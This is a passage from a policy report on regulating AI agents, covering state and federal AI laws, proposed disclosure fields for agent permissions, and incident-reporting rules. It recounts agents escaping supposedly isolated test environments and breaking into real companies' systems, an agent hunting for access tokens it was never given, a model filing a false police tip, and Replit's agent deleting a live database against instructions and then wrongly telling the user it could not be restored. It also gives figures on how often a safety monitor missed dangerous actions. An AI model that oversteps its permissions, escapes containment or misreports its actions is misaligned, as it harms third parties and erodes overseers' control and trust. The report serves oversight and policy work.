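California's law has been in force for 11 months, but its results are hard to judge from outside because incident reports are confidential. The public can read developers' frameworks and transparency reports, and can check whether a developer published a transparency report for its latest model. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish anonymized summaries of incident reports until January 1, 2027, and New York's annual reports start on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Until then, the lack of public information about incidents doesn't show that developers have reported none, or that they have reported all of them.

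*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law's basic design. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, the harm may come first. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and makes them disclose the evidence, while the state checks their claims. In this view, the law for now mainly produces information that lawmakers can use to write later laws.

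That is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but the law has yet to meet the standard it sets. More than a year after the law passed, Ziosi and colleagues still treat basic questions as open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. They also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the outside organizations that evaluate AI systems. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so both have relevant expertise, and the second also has a stake in the law.

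The public AI frameworks describe processes, as companies' annual cybersecurity sections do under securities law, so they too may read much the same whether or not a developer has had incidents. Unlike the mine safety records, the anonymized summaries will not name anyone, so they will put no pressure on individual developers. They may still help officials and researchers see which failures are becoming common.

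Confidential reporting could still improve safety if the state acts on the reports. The Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers, and Davis Polk explains that a new office inside it will administer the RAISE Act and enforce parts of it against large developers. An official who reads similar reports from three developers can ask each one what it has changed. Whether officials do this will depend more on staff and budgets than on the wording of the definition.

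### The three federal proposals

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that none of the three would override stronger state laws, so developers would have to meet the federal duties on top of the state ones.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, drawing on a longer discussion draft from June called the Great American AI Act. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the July version includes a public register of developers and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Four kinds of event trigger the deadline, and three of them require no actual harm. Trahan has since revised the bill.

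Dropping the harm requirement is a major change from the state laws because it would let a regulator learn from near misses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found the same feature in the June draft, along with three other differences from the state laws. The draft did not limit catastrophic risk to a single incident, which would make it easier to count the same error across thousands of customers. But it left out models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, which is the one event that California counts even without harm. It also covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the state laws apply their basic duties to frontier developers of any size.

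The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would bring in mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency from frontier laboratories, with civil penalties for violations, according to the press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would also place government evaluators inside the companies, so officials could compare what a developer reports with what its systems do. Federal mine inspectors provided this kind of check, but securities law has no equivalent for a company's account of its own cyber defences.

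Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues explain that it would rely on independent organizations to verify the developer's claims. An approval system gives the regulator leverage, because it can stop a developer that withholds test results from selling its model. The system helps deployers much less, because they learn that the model passed but still have to decide how much money to let the agent spend.

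All three proposals focus on frontier models, as the state laws do. That suits their main purpose, but an agent company that buys its model from a supplier might not have to report a failure even if its own software caused it. The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would not have to comply with most of it until the middle of 2028.

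## What should developers have to disclose about autonomy and permissions?

American AI laws don't require developers to disclose what an agent can access and when it acts on its own. Since 2024, researchers, standards bodies and lawmakers have been drafting parts of such a disclosure.

### Where existing proposals agree

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed giving each agent an identifier with an attached "agent card" containing information to help people investigate incidents. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) found that practitioners wanted this kind of card, similar to a nutrition label, to name the developer and deployer, list the agent's tools and state its level of autonomy. They also wanted evidence of *least privilege*, the security principle that a program should have only the access its job requires.

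"Agent card" can also mean a machine-readable file used in the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard that lets agents work with one another. The file sits at a fixed web address and lists an agent's abilities and how to connect to it. A developer can sign the file cryptographically. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) explains that a signature proves who published the file and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that a request sent under the protocol does not show whether the agent has authority to make it. If the building firm's agent ordered $40,000 of timber this way, the merchant's system could confirm which agent had placed the order, but not whether the firm's owner had allowed it to spend that much.

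Governments have addressed agents' autonomy and permissions through guidance and draft law. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions let it do. It advises organizations to tell users what actions the agent can take, what data it can access and what users are responsible for. In the United States, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) project on identifying agents, limiting their access and linking their actions to the people they act for.

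Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would let consumers use agents to act for them on large online platforms. The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), would require the user's authorization to be limited in scope and revocable, and the agent to keep real-time records of its actions. Warner introduced the bill on July 21 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

Most of these proposals call for disclosing who is responsible for the agent, what it can access, how independently it acts and how a user can withdraw its access. Few call for figures on how often it fails. *Policy Cards* (2025) identifies another gap: model and system cards describe how a developer trained or tested a system but not the limits it must obey.

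### Ten fields

The table adds failure rates and recent changes to the facts that the proposals share. It is an example meant for debate, and nobody has tested this list.

| Field | Who would use it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of unattended runs | Deployers deciding how often to look in | Examine the developer's logs |
| Actions that need approval | Deployers setting limits | Try the actions in a test account |
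| Consequential actions taken without approval | Insurers and regulators estimating how much happens unsupervised | Sample the logs |
| Default access | Deployers, and people whose data the agent reads | Install the agent and change nothing |
| Write and payment rights | Deployers and insurers estimating the largest possible loss | Attempt payments and edits in a test account |
| Credentials | Security staff limiting the damage from a hijacked agent | Inspect access tokens and login records |
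| Network reach | Security staff and researchers | Direct the agent to forbidden addresses |
| Revocation | Deployers, once something has gone wrong | Withdraw access and time how long the agent keeps working |
| Failure rates in tests | Deployers and researchers comparing products | Repeat the tests |
| Changes since the last version | Existing customers | Compare with archived versions |

A customer with an ordinary account could check many of these answers, including four of the five on permissions. That is a big advantage over a risk factor section, which investors mostly have to take on trust.

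### Measuring autonomy

A high percentile of run length is a better measure of autonomy than the longest unattended run, which may only be a session that somebody forgot to close. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long the coding agent Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and barely moved, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A developer that published only the median would have hidden this increase.

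Time is still an imperfect measure, because a faster model can do more damage in the same 45 minutes. Developers should also report how many actions the agent took during these long runs.

The second field records which actions need a person's approval by default and whether the customer can switch off that requirement. IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. A list like this is easy to test, but it does not show whether anyone reads the approval requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests.

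The third field is the share of consequential actions the agent took without approval. "Consequential" needs a fixed definition, such as spending money, contacting outsiders, deleting records or changing who has access to something. Otherwise a developer could improve its figure by counting every file the agent opened.

Published averages cannot replace this field. Anthropic studied about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Around 73% appeared to have some human involvement, which leaves roughly 270,000 with no sign of it, and 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. But these averages don't show how many of the irreversible actions involved a person, which could be all or none of them. The figures are also estimates by Anthropic's own model, which tended to overstate human involvement.

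A critic could fairly object that requiring this field would dictate how developers build agents. If a high share of unapproved actions looks bad, developers can easily lower it by adding approval requests, which people will click through. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in opposing laws that require a person to approve every action, but its data support its argument against them. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

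Developers should publish how often people refuse an agent's requests for permission, how often they interrupt it, and the share of its actions that no one approved. A very low refusal rate may mean that the agent rarely proposes anything foolish, or that nobody is paying attention. Outsiders can't tell which from the number alone, so regulators should not set a target for the refusal rate.

### What the agent can reach

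*Default access* covers what the agent can read as soon as a customer connects it. Developers should disclose write and payment rights separately, because an agent that can only read a mailbox can leak its contents but cannot send messages from it. IMDA also distinguishes reading from writing, and separates agents confined to a sealed-off environment from those that can use an organization's internal systems or outside services. For payments, developers should disclose the most the agent can send at once and in a day.

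The credentials field shows whose login or token the agent uses. If the building firm's agent logs in with the owner's password, it can do whatever the owner can, and the bank's records won't show which of them acted. If the agent has its own limited token, the owner can cancel that token without changing anything else. Participants in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* wanted proof that an agent doesn't inherit a person's broad access rights.

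A list of intended permissions may also leave out access that the agent has in practice. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to log in partway through a task and began searching the computer's files for other access tokens. Nobody had given it those tokens, but it could access them. This field should therefore state what the agent is technically able to use, and someone has to test whether that statement is accurate.

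Network reach needs testing for the same reason. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A developer that believed the environment was isolated could have written "no internet access" in this field and been wrong.

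Developers should disclose more about revocation than how to switch the agent off. The building firm's owner also needs to know how soon the agent loses its access, whether payments in progress continue, and whether the agent has passed any of its authority to other agents. Warner's draft would forbid an agent from passing authority to another company's agent without the user's specific agreement, and would require an easy way to withdraw permission.

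The objection that disclosure helps attackers is strongest for permission fields. If a developer publishes that its agent pays up to $500 without asking, fraudsters will send invoices for $499. They could learn the default by buying the product, but publication makes it easier to find. Developers should publish the default and the range of settings, which customers need when choosing a product, while each deployer keeps its own limit private. The location of stored credentials and the exact wording of successful attacks should go only to assessors, regulators and customers who need them. The SEC's cyber rule has a similar exception for technical details that would hamper a company's response.

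Trade secrets are less of a problem, because none of the ten fields requires a developer to reveal its model, its training data or its instructions to the agent, and a competitor with an account can observe most of the answers. The usage figures are more sensitive, since a count of two million payments in a quarter reveals a lot about sales. A developer could publish the percentage with a broad range for the total, and give the exact count to an assessor.

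### Failure rates and what they are rates of

A failure rate means little without the number of trials, the kind of task and how hard testers tried to cause failures. In an unusually clear published example, Anthropic tested how many dangerous actions got past a filter it built to review Claude Code's riskier actions in place of a person.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Share the filter missed | 95% confidence interval |
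|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions | 52 | 17% | about 9% to 30% |
| Artificial attempts to send out private data | 1,000 | 5.7% | about 4% to 7% |

The intervals come from a standard formula for proportions. The smaller test gives a much less precise estimate, but it uses real behaviour, and Anthropic calls its 17% result "the honest number". A developer that wanted to look good could have published only the 5.7%, which would have seemed more impressive because of its large sample.

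The effort testers put into their attacks matters as much as the sample. Attribit ID's *Security leaders* reports that in work by NIST and the UK AI Security Institute, attacks on AI agents succeeded 11% of the time at first and 81% after researchers had optimized them. Attribit ID sells security products and reports this second-hand, but the direction is unsurprising, since attackers can revise attempts that fail, as invoice fraudsters do. A developer should therefore report two rates, one for a standard set of attacks that every developer uses and one for attacks that testers have adapted to its agent.

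These rates must describe the finished agent rather than the model alone, and they become outdated when a new model, tool or default setting changes how the agent behaves. IMDA warns that small changes can have outsized effects in complex systems. The last field would therefore list any change to the other nine answers and any replacement of the underlying model. Because developers may update an agent every week, they should have to revise the disclosure when such a change occurs rather than on a fixed schedule. Minor edits, such as correcting a spelling mistake on a settings page, would not require a new filing.

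### One sentence, rewritten

Suppose the developer of the building firm's agent publishes this: "Our agent connects securely to your email and payment accounts to help manage invoices, with appropriate human oversight, and may occasionally make mistakes." Almost any competitor could publish the same sentence. The completed fields might look like this, with invented figures for one quarter.

| Field | Answer |
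|---|---|
| Unattended runs | Half last under 40 seconds; 1 in 1,000 lasts more than 3 hours and includes over 600 actions |
| Approval needed by default | For payments over $500 and payments to new suppliers, but not for changing a known supplier's bank details. Customers can raise the limit to $10,000, and 23% have raised it |
| Consequential actions without approval | 1.64 million of 2 million payments (82%), worth $310 million of $1.9 billion (16%), and all outgoing emails. Customers refused 3% of approval requests |
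| Default access | Every message and attachment in the connected mailbox |
| Write and payment rights | Sends email in the customer's name; pays up to $10,000 at a time and $50,000 a day from one account |
| Credentials | A separate token for each service, never the owner's password |
| Network reach | The mailbox, the bank and the accounting software; cannot open links |
| Revocation | New payments stop within a minute; the agent cannot recall payments already sent |
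| Tests | Paid 14 of 2,000 standard forged invoices (0.7%) and 118 of 2,000 that testers adapted to the agent (5.9%) |
| Changes | Default approval limit raised from $250 to $500; new underlying model |

The most valuable answer is that the agent will change a known supplier's bank details without asking. The fraudster posing as the timber merchant relied on this, and nothing in the original sentence suggests it.

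The owner can also use these figures to choose a limit. If fraudsters send the firm 200 forged invoices a year, one or two would succeed at the first test rate and about 12 at the second. With the $500 limit, 12 unapproved payments would cost at most $6,000. With a $10,000 limit, they could cost $120,000. Real fraudsters may succeed more or less often than the testers did.

### Fixed questions or "if material"?

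A rule could make every developer answer all ten questions, or only those whose answers are material. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation favours the second approach for securities filings, and its best evidence is about the length of those filings. It cites Dyer and colleagues (2017), who found that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to 50,000 in 2013. You and Zhang (2009) found that share prices immediately reflected only 56% of the relevant information in the more complex reports, and reflected the rest over the next 12 months.

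Ten short answers total far fewer than 50,000 words, but the list could grow as Regulation S-K did, one reasonable item at a time. A legislature could cap the number of fields, so that a regulator would have to remove one before adding another.

A materiality condition would save developers less work than it seems to. The Committee points out that a company still has to gather and analyse the information before deciding that an item is immaterial. A developer can look up an agent's payment limit more easily than it can debate whether the limit is material.

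Fixed questions also stop a developer from deciding for itself what to leave out. If it may omit whatever it considers immaterial, a missing test result could mean that it ran no test or that its lawyer thought the result unimportant. If it has to answer, it must say when it ran no test, which is useful to know. The questions should be about settings and results, though, because companies with and without past attacks gave much the same answers to the SEC's fixed questions about cyber processes.

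No fixed list can anticipate everything, so developers should answer one open question in addition to the ten specific ones. Materiality is the right test for that question. The developer would disclose any other fact it knows if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable deployer would consider it important in deciding what to let the agent do. One such fact would be that a memory feature sometimes carries an instruction from one customer's email into later work. Limiting the question to known facts and excluding predictions would remove much of the incentive to list everything that might go wrong.

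Small developers could find even this burdensome, but exempting them by revenue could give them a reason to stay small. The Committee cites Ewens and colleagues (2024), who found that listed companies held back their growth to stay under the thresholds for heavier disclosure. A small developer's agent can also do just as much harm to a person, for example by emptying their account. It makes more sense to scale the duty to the agent's powers. Developers would have to give answers about access and credentials for an agent that only reads and drafts, and all ten answers for one that can pay, send or delete. A start-up that cannot afford tests could lawfully write "not tested" and let customers judge for themselves.

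### Who answers when the customer sets the permissions?

The company that supplies the model often cannot see how customers use it. Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, and that an agent that seems to act alone may have a person checking its work later. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms generally leave it to customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system.

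A workable principle is that whoever sets a permission discloses it. The developer would publish the default settings, the most permissive settings a customer can choose, and the settings it used in tests. The deployer would disclose its chosen settings only to the people they affect.

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, Loosemore (2026) lists what a business needs to know about someone else's agent: who sent it, what that person allowed, how much it may spend, when the permission expires, and whether the person has since cancelled it. An agent could send these facts with each request. A timber merchant would then learn that a building firm's agent may order up to $5,000 of timber until Friday, and the agent would reveal nothing to fraudsters. But Loosemore warns that some agents work inside the customer's ordinary browser, where a business can't distinguish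 them from the customer. Businesses will still need their own spending caps and confirmation steps.

The building firm's owner should not need a lawyer to prepare the notice, since the software can generate it from the agent's settings. A bank that uses agents to handle thousands of customers' accounts has more to explain, and could reasonably be required to publish its own version of the permission fields.

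Deployers may also choose settings that nobody has tested. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body sets an agent's highest permitted level of autonomy, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. That would be a form of licensing, and a new tool could require a new certificate. A lighter rule would make the software warn customers when they go beyond the tested settings. An owner who then raises the limit to $10,000 is responsible for that decision. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organizations likewise remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they built or bought them.

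### What would make the answers believable?

The easiest safeguard is to have a named executive sign the disclosure, as executives of listed companies already do for annual reports. An executive who has to sign will probably ask the engineers where the numbers came from. But the signature only shows who vouched for the numbers, which may be wrong even if the executive is honest.

Liability gives developers a stronger reason to be accurate, but it can also make their disclosures vaguer, as the SolarWinds case suggested. Debevoise's *Agent Washing* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that companies can face liability for playing down an agent's limitations as well as for exaggerating its abilities. Fixed questions help by preventing developers from answering in general terms, provided that the penalty for leaving an answer blank is at least as large as the penalty for an honest mistake.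 A developer that ran the prescribed test and reported the result should not be liable merely because the agent later did worse.

The size of the penalty matters too. Warner's draft would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the Act and treat each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, so a false statement to 200,000 customers could cost far more than California's maximum of $1 million. Even so, liability works only if someone discovers the error, and few customers will investigate a $40 loss.

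Outside assessors with access to the records can look for errors before anyone loses money. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their own activity automatically, which is hard to expect of human staff. An assessor could draw 300 payments at random and check whether the developer had correctly recorded a person's approval for each. If all 300 were right, the assessor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records were wrong, because if 1% were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

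This check depends on complete logs, and Booth and colleagues list tamper-proof logging as an open question. Outside access helped establish what happened in the Hugging Face case, but only after the break-in was over. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had carried out the attack. An assessment done in March also doesn't cover the version released in April, or how a particular customer has set it up.

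Assessors need independence as well as access. Warner's draft would let the FTC recognize private certification bodies, and would presume that a certified agent complies with the Act's duties unless someone proves otherwise. It would exclude any body that gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform. A body that earned a third of its revenue from each of three developers would still qualify, though it would have a strong incentive not to offend any of them. Because a certificate would help developers so much in court, they would also have reason to look for the most lenient body. The regulator could reduce both problems by assigning assessors itself and publishing how often each one finds faults.

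### The case for no mandate

Large customers can already get much of this information by refusing to buy without it. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies' lawyers to put terms on security, logging, incident notices and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers. A bank has the leverage to insist on such terms, so a legislature might reasonably leave it to negotiate. But the building firm has to accept the standard terms, and the timber merchant has no contract with the developer.

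Any list may also soon be out of date. Booth and colleagues still ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict at deployment. This is a good reason to keep the definitions out of the statute and let an agency revise them every year.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has shown that publishing an agent's permissions reduces harm. The best precedent, the mine safety rule, worked where federal inspectors and powerful investors were also watching, and neither group watches most agent developers' permissions. But the objection is much weaker against the five permission fields, which mostly copy settings a developer already has on file, than against duties that could be expensive, such as repeated testing and outside assessment. A cautious legislature could require those five fields first and add failure rates once developers and researchers have agreed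 on a standard test.

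## Which agent incidents should be reported, to whom and how fast?

Incident reports show what an agent has done, while published settings and test results show what it is likely to do. The reports sometimes also show that the developer was wrong about the settings. In 2026, for example, Anthropic believed that a group of its cybersecurity tests had no internet access, and discovered the mistake only when it reviewed the records.

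### Three incidents

Anthropic began that search after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. The models had been instructed to break into made-up companies and told that everything they could reach was simulated. One model took login details from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Another published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, including one at a security company. A third broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

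The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. Anthropic identified all three on July 24, sent notices to the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The first two organizations it reached had not noticed anything. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which it had missed in its first search and found only in August.

The second case did far less damage but went unnoticed for almost as long. An Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. On the night of July 18, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic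 found the tip on September 28 and told the police, who had not known about it, on October 7. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The third case involved a paying customer. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It could do this because it had permission to write to the live database during development. The agent then told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not restore the database. He recovered the data and described the episode on social media. Replit's chief executive apologized within days and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

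| | Harm | Time until discovery | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during tests | Stolen login details, exposed data and some deleted records | About three months for the April case, seven for the January one | Anthropic, which told the first victims three days later and the public six days later |
| False police tip | A false lead in a murder case, stopped by a spam filter | 72 days | Anthropic, then the police after nine days and the public after eleven |
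| Deleted database | Loss of live records, later restored | Less than a day | The customer, then anyone who read his posts |

Lemkin could see the damage himself, but the police and the companies in the first case depended on Anthropic to tell them. The SEC's cyber rule was written for incidents in which the company that files the report is usually the victim. With AI agents, the company holding the evidence may instead be the one whose product did the harm.

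### Which rules would have caught them?

The next table applies five triggers to the three cases, as if every rule covered each developer. In fact, Anthropic was not yet listed in July, New York's RAISE Act has not taken effect, and Replit is private and builds on other companies' models.

| Trigger | Break-ins | False tip | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial materiality | Arguable | No | No |
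| California's SB 53 | Probably not | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | No | No |
| EU serious-incident test | Possibly | No | Probably not |
| Agent exceeded its permitted limits | Yes | Depends on whose limits count | Yes |

Anthropic included the break-ins in its prospectus, so a financial materiality test might cover them. The test would not cover the false tip at any developer of Anthropic's size, because wasting an afternoon of Philadelphia detectives' time has no financial effect on the developer's shareholders.

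The two state laws mostly require reporting only when an incident involves death, injury or catastrophe, so they would miss most break-ins, however many systems an agent entered. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The next month, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

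According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion could matter for agents in particular, because an agent is always a model combined with other software. After an accident like Lemkin's, the model's supplier could blame the lack of separation between databases, and the company that built the agent would not be a frontier developer.

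Of the existing laws, the EU's rules come closest to requiring a report, because the code of practice for the most capable models calls for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. It is debatable whether the break-ins were serious enough and whether the code covers a research model that Anthropic had not released. The EU's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems would not cover the other two cases, since neither writing software nor browsing random web pages is a listed use.

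The last trigger, the only one of the five designed to cover near misses, applies whenever an agent acts outside its permitted limits, whatever the loss. It covers the break-ins without anyone having to value the stolen data, and the deleted database even though Lemkin got his records back.

If only breaches of the developer's own instructions count as incidents, a developer that sets fewer limits will have fewer incidents to report. On a narrow reading, the model in the false tip case stayed within its limits. Anthropic had instructed it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The instructions in the break-in cases also did not say which systems were off limits.

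A better definition would also count limits set by law and by whoever owns the system that the agent acts on. The Philadelphia police invite tips from people who know something, so an invented tip is outside their permission even if Anthropic did not forbid it. The wider definition matters because third parties have no say in an agent's instructions but were often the people harmed, according to research on public incident databases cited by Allmendinger and colleagues.

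Even the wider definition misses harm that an agent causes while acting within its permissions. For example, the building firm's agent broke no limit when it sent $9,000 to a fraudster. A rule for agents therefore needs a second trigger for actual harm, with a threshold far below California's. Losses with the same cause should count together toward that threshold.

### How to avoid 2,000 reports a day

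A trigger that ignores the size of the loss could produce too many reports, most of them about minor errors such as misfiled emails. Suppose a developer has a million customers whose agents each carry out 20 tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 goes beyond what the agent was allowed to do. That developer would have 2,000 reportable events a day, or 730,000 a year, which is more than all the drug side-effect reports that American regulators logged in 2009. If each report took ten minutes to read, reading them would take about 42 officials working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

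Nobody knows how often agent incidents occur. In Anthropic's first review, models entered an outside organization's systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But those models had been told to break into something and ran without the usual safeguards, so the figure is a poor guide to how agents behave in routine work such as paying bills.

Drug regulation offers a way to sort the reports. An American drug company must report a side effect individually within 15 days if it is both serious and unexpected, and puts most of the others in periodic reports. Agent developers could likewise report an event individually if the agent did any of the following:

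- acted on the systems of someone outside the customer's organization without permission
- deleted or leaked records, or moved money, above a set amount
- got around a control that was meant to stop it

They would report everything else as quarterly totals by category. Repeated failures with the same cause would count as one incident with a running total. All three cases above would get individual reports. If 1% of the 730,000 events needed individual reports, the regulator would receive 20 a day before repeated failures were grouped, which a small office could handle.

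The drawback of this arrangement is that developers decide which events are minor. A developer that wants to avoid attention can report an awkward event only in its quarterly totals, so officials would need the power to check a sample of the events classed as minor. They would also need staff who can understand an agent's logs.

### When should the clock start?

If a developer had 72 hours to report an incident, the deadline for reporting the false tip would depend on when that period started. If it started with the agent's action, the report was due on July 21, when nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip. If it started at discovery, the report was due on October 1, and the notice Anthropic gave the police on October 7 would have been six days late. If it started when the company decided the event was important, as under the SEC's cyber rule, there may have been no deadline, because a company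 could reasonably decide that a tip in a spam folder is unimportant.

If a reporting deadline starts only when the company decides that an incident is material, the company has a reason to decide slowly. The SEC accepts this problem because the reports it requires exist to tell investors which incidents are material, and a company cannot do that until it has decided. A safety regulator needs to know that an agent entered someone else's system, whether or not the company has decided that the incident is important.

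Discovery is a better starting point for the deadline, but the law has to define it. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23, when it found records suggesting that models might have reached the internet, and confirmed the three break-ins the next day. A company that wanted more time could argue that it needed much longer to confirm a suspicion. The federal law on critical infrastructure therefore starts its 72 hours when a company "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred. The American rule on automated vehicle crashes is stricter still, because its deadline starts when a company receives notice of a crash, even if the notice is an unverified customer complaint, lawsuit or news story.

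The vehicle rule's approach is probably right for agents when outsiders are harmed, because a merchant complaining about a missing payment may be the only person who has noticed. It would be too strict for every complaint that an agent misbehaved, since many will turn out to involve an instruction the customer forgot giving. A workable compromise would give the developer a few days to check a credible complaint, after which the 72 hours would begin even if the check was unfinished.

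Even a well-defined discovery rule lets a developer avoid deadlines by not looking for incidents. Anthropic looked because of what had happened at OpenAI. Otherwise, the April break-ins might still be unknown, even to the victims. Developers should therefore also have to keep logs and search them at regular intervals. Each report should give the dates of the event, its discovery and the notice to the people affected, so that readers can see where the delay occurred. The false tip took 72 days to find and nine more to pass on, so faster detection would have saved far more time than faster reporting.

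### Public crash reports for automated vehicles

The closest working model of event-based reporting for autonomous machines is a Standing General Order issued in June 2021 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. It requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, such as robotaxis, and cars with advanced driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The company does not have to decide whether the system was to blame, so disputes over fault don't delay the report. An agent rule could use a similar test, based only on whether the agent took the action in question.

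The order originally gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. A 2025 amendment extended this to five days. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was that a vehicle needed towing, and of minor robotaxi crashes with less than about $1,000 of damage. Some of these changes were sensible, since minor crashes teach little and a one-day report often contains little more than the time and place. But a safety agency would want to know about near misses, such as when a driver-assistance system steers a vehicle into a barrier and the vehicle needs a tow but nobody is hurt.

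NHTSA publishes most of the data with the companies' names. Companies can ask it to withhold some details as business secrets, including the description of what happened, and Tesla has often done so. A reader may then learn where a crash happened without learning what the car did.

The larger problem is that the order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 driver-assistance crashes over about ten months, including 273 involving Teslas and 90 involving Hondas. If, hypothetically, the Teslas had driven a billion miles with the system on and the Hondas 100 million, Honda's crash rate would be higher, at 0.9 per million miles against Tesla's 0.27. NHTSA warned against comparing the companies because it lacked mileage data and because Teslas send crash data to their maker automatically, while other carmakers often learn of a crash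 only if a customer complains.

A rule could require agent developers to report the number of tasks or payments alongside the number of incidents, so that outsiders can calculate incident rates. Developers have less excuse for omitting these totals because their systems already record each task in order to bill for it. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, publishes its mileage voluntarily, which is why outsiders can calculate crash rates for its cars.

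### Confidential reports in aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

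The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may call with questions before they remove the names. The analysts warn the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards and put the anonymous accounts in a public database. The system has received more than two million reports.

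If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will generally not fine the person responsible or suspend their licence, provided that they reported it within ten days, did not act deliberately and have a clean recent record. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must report accidents separately to the National Transportation Safety Board, which publishes its findings.

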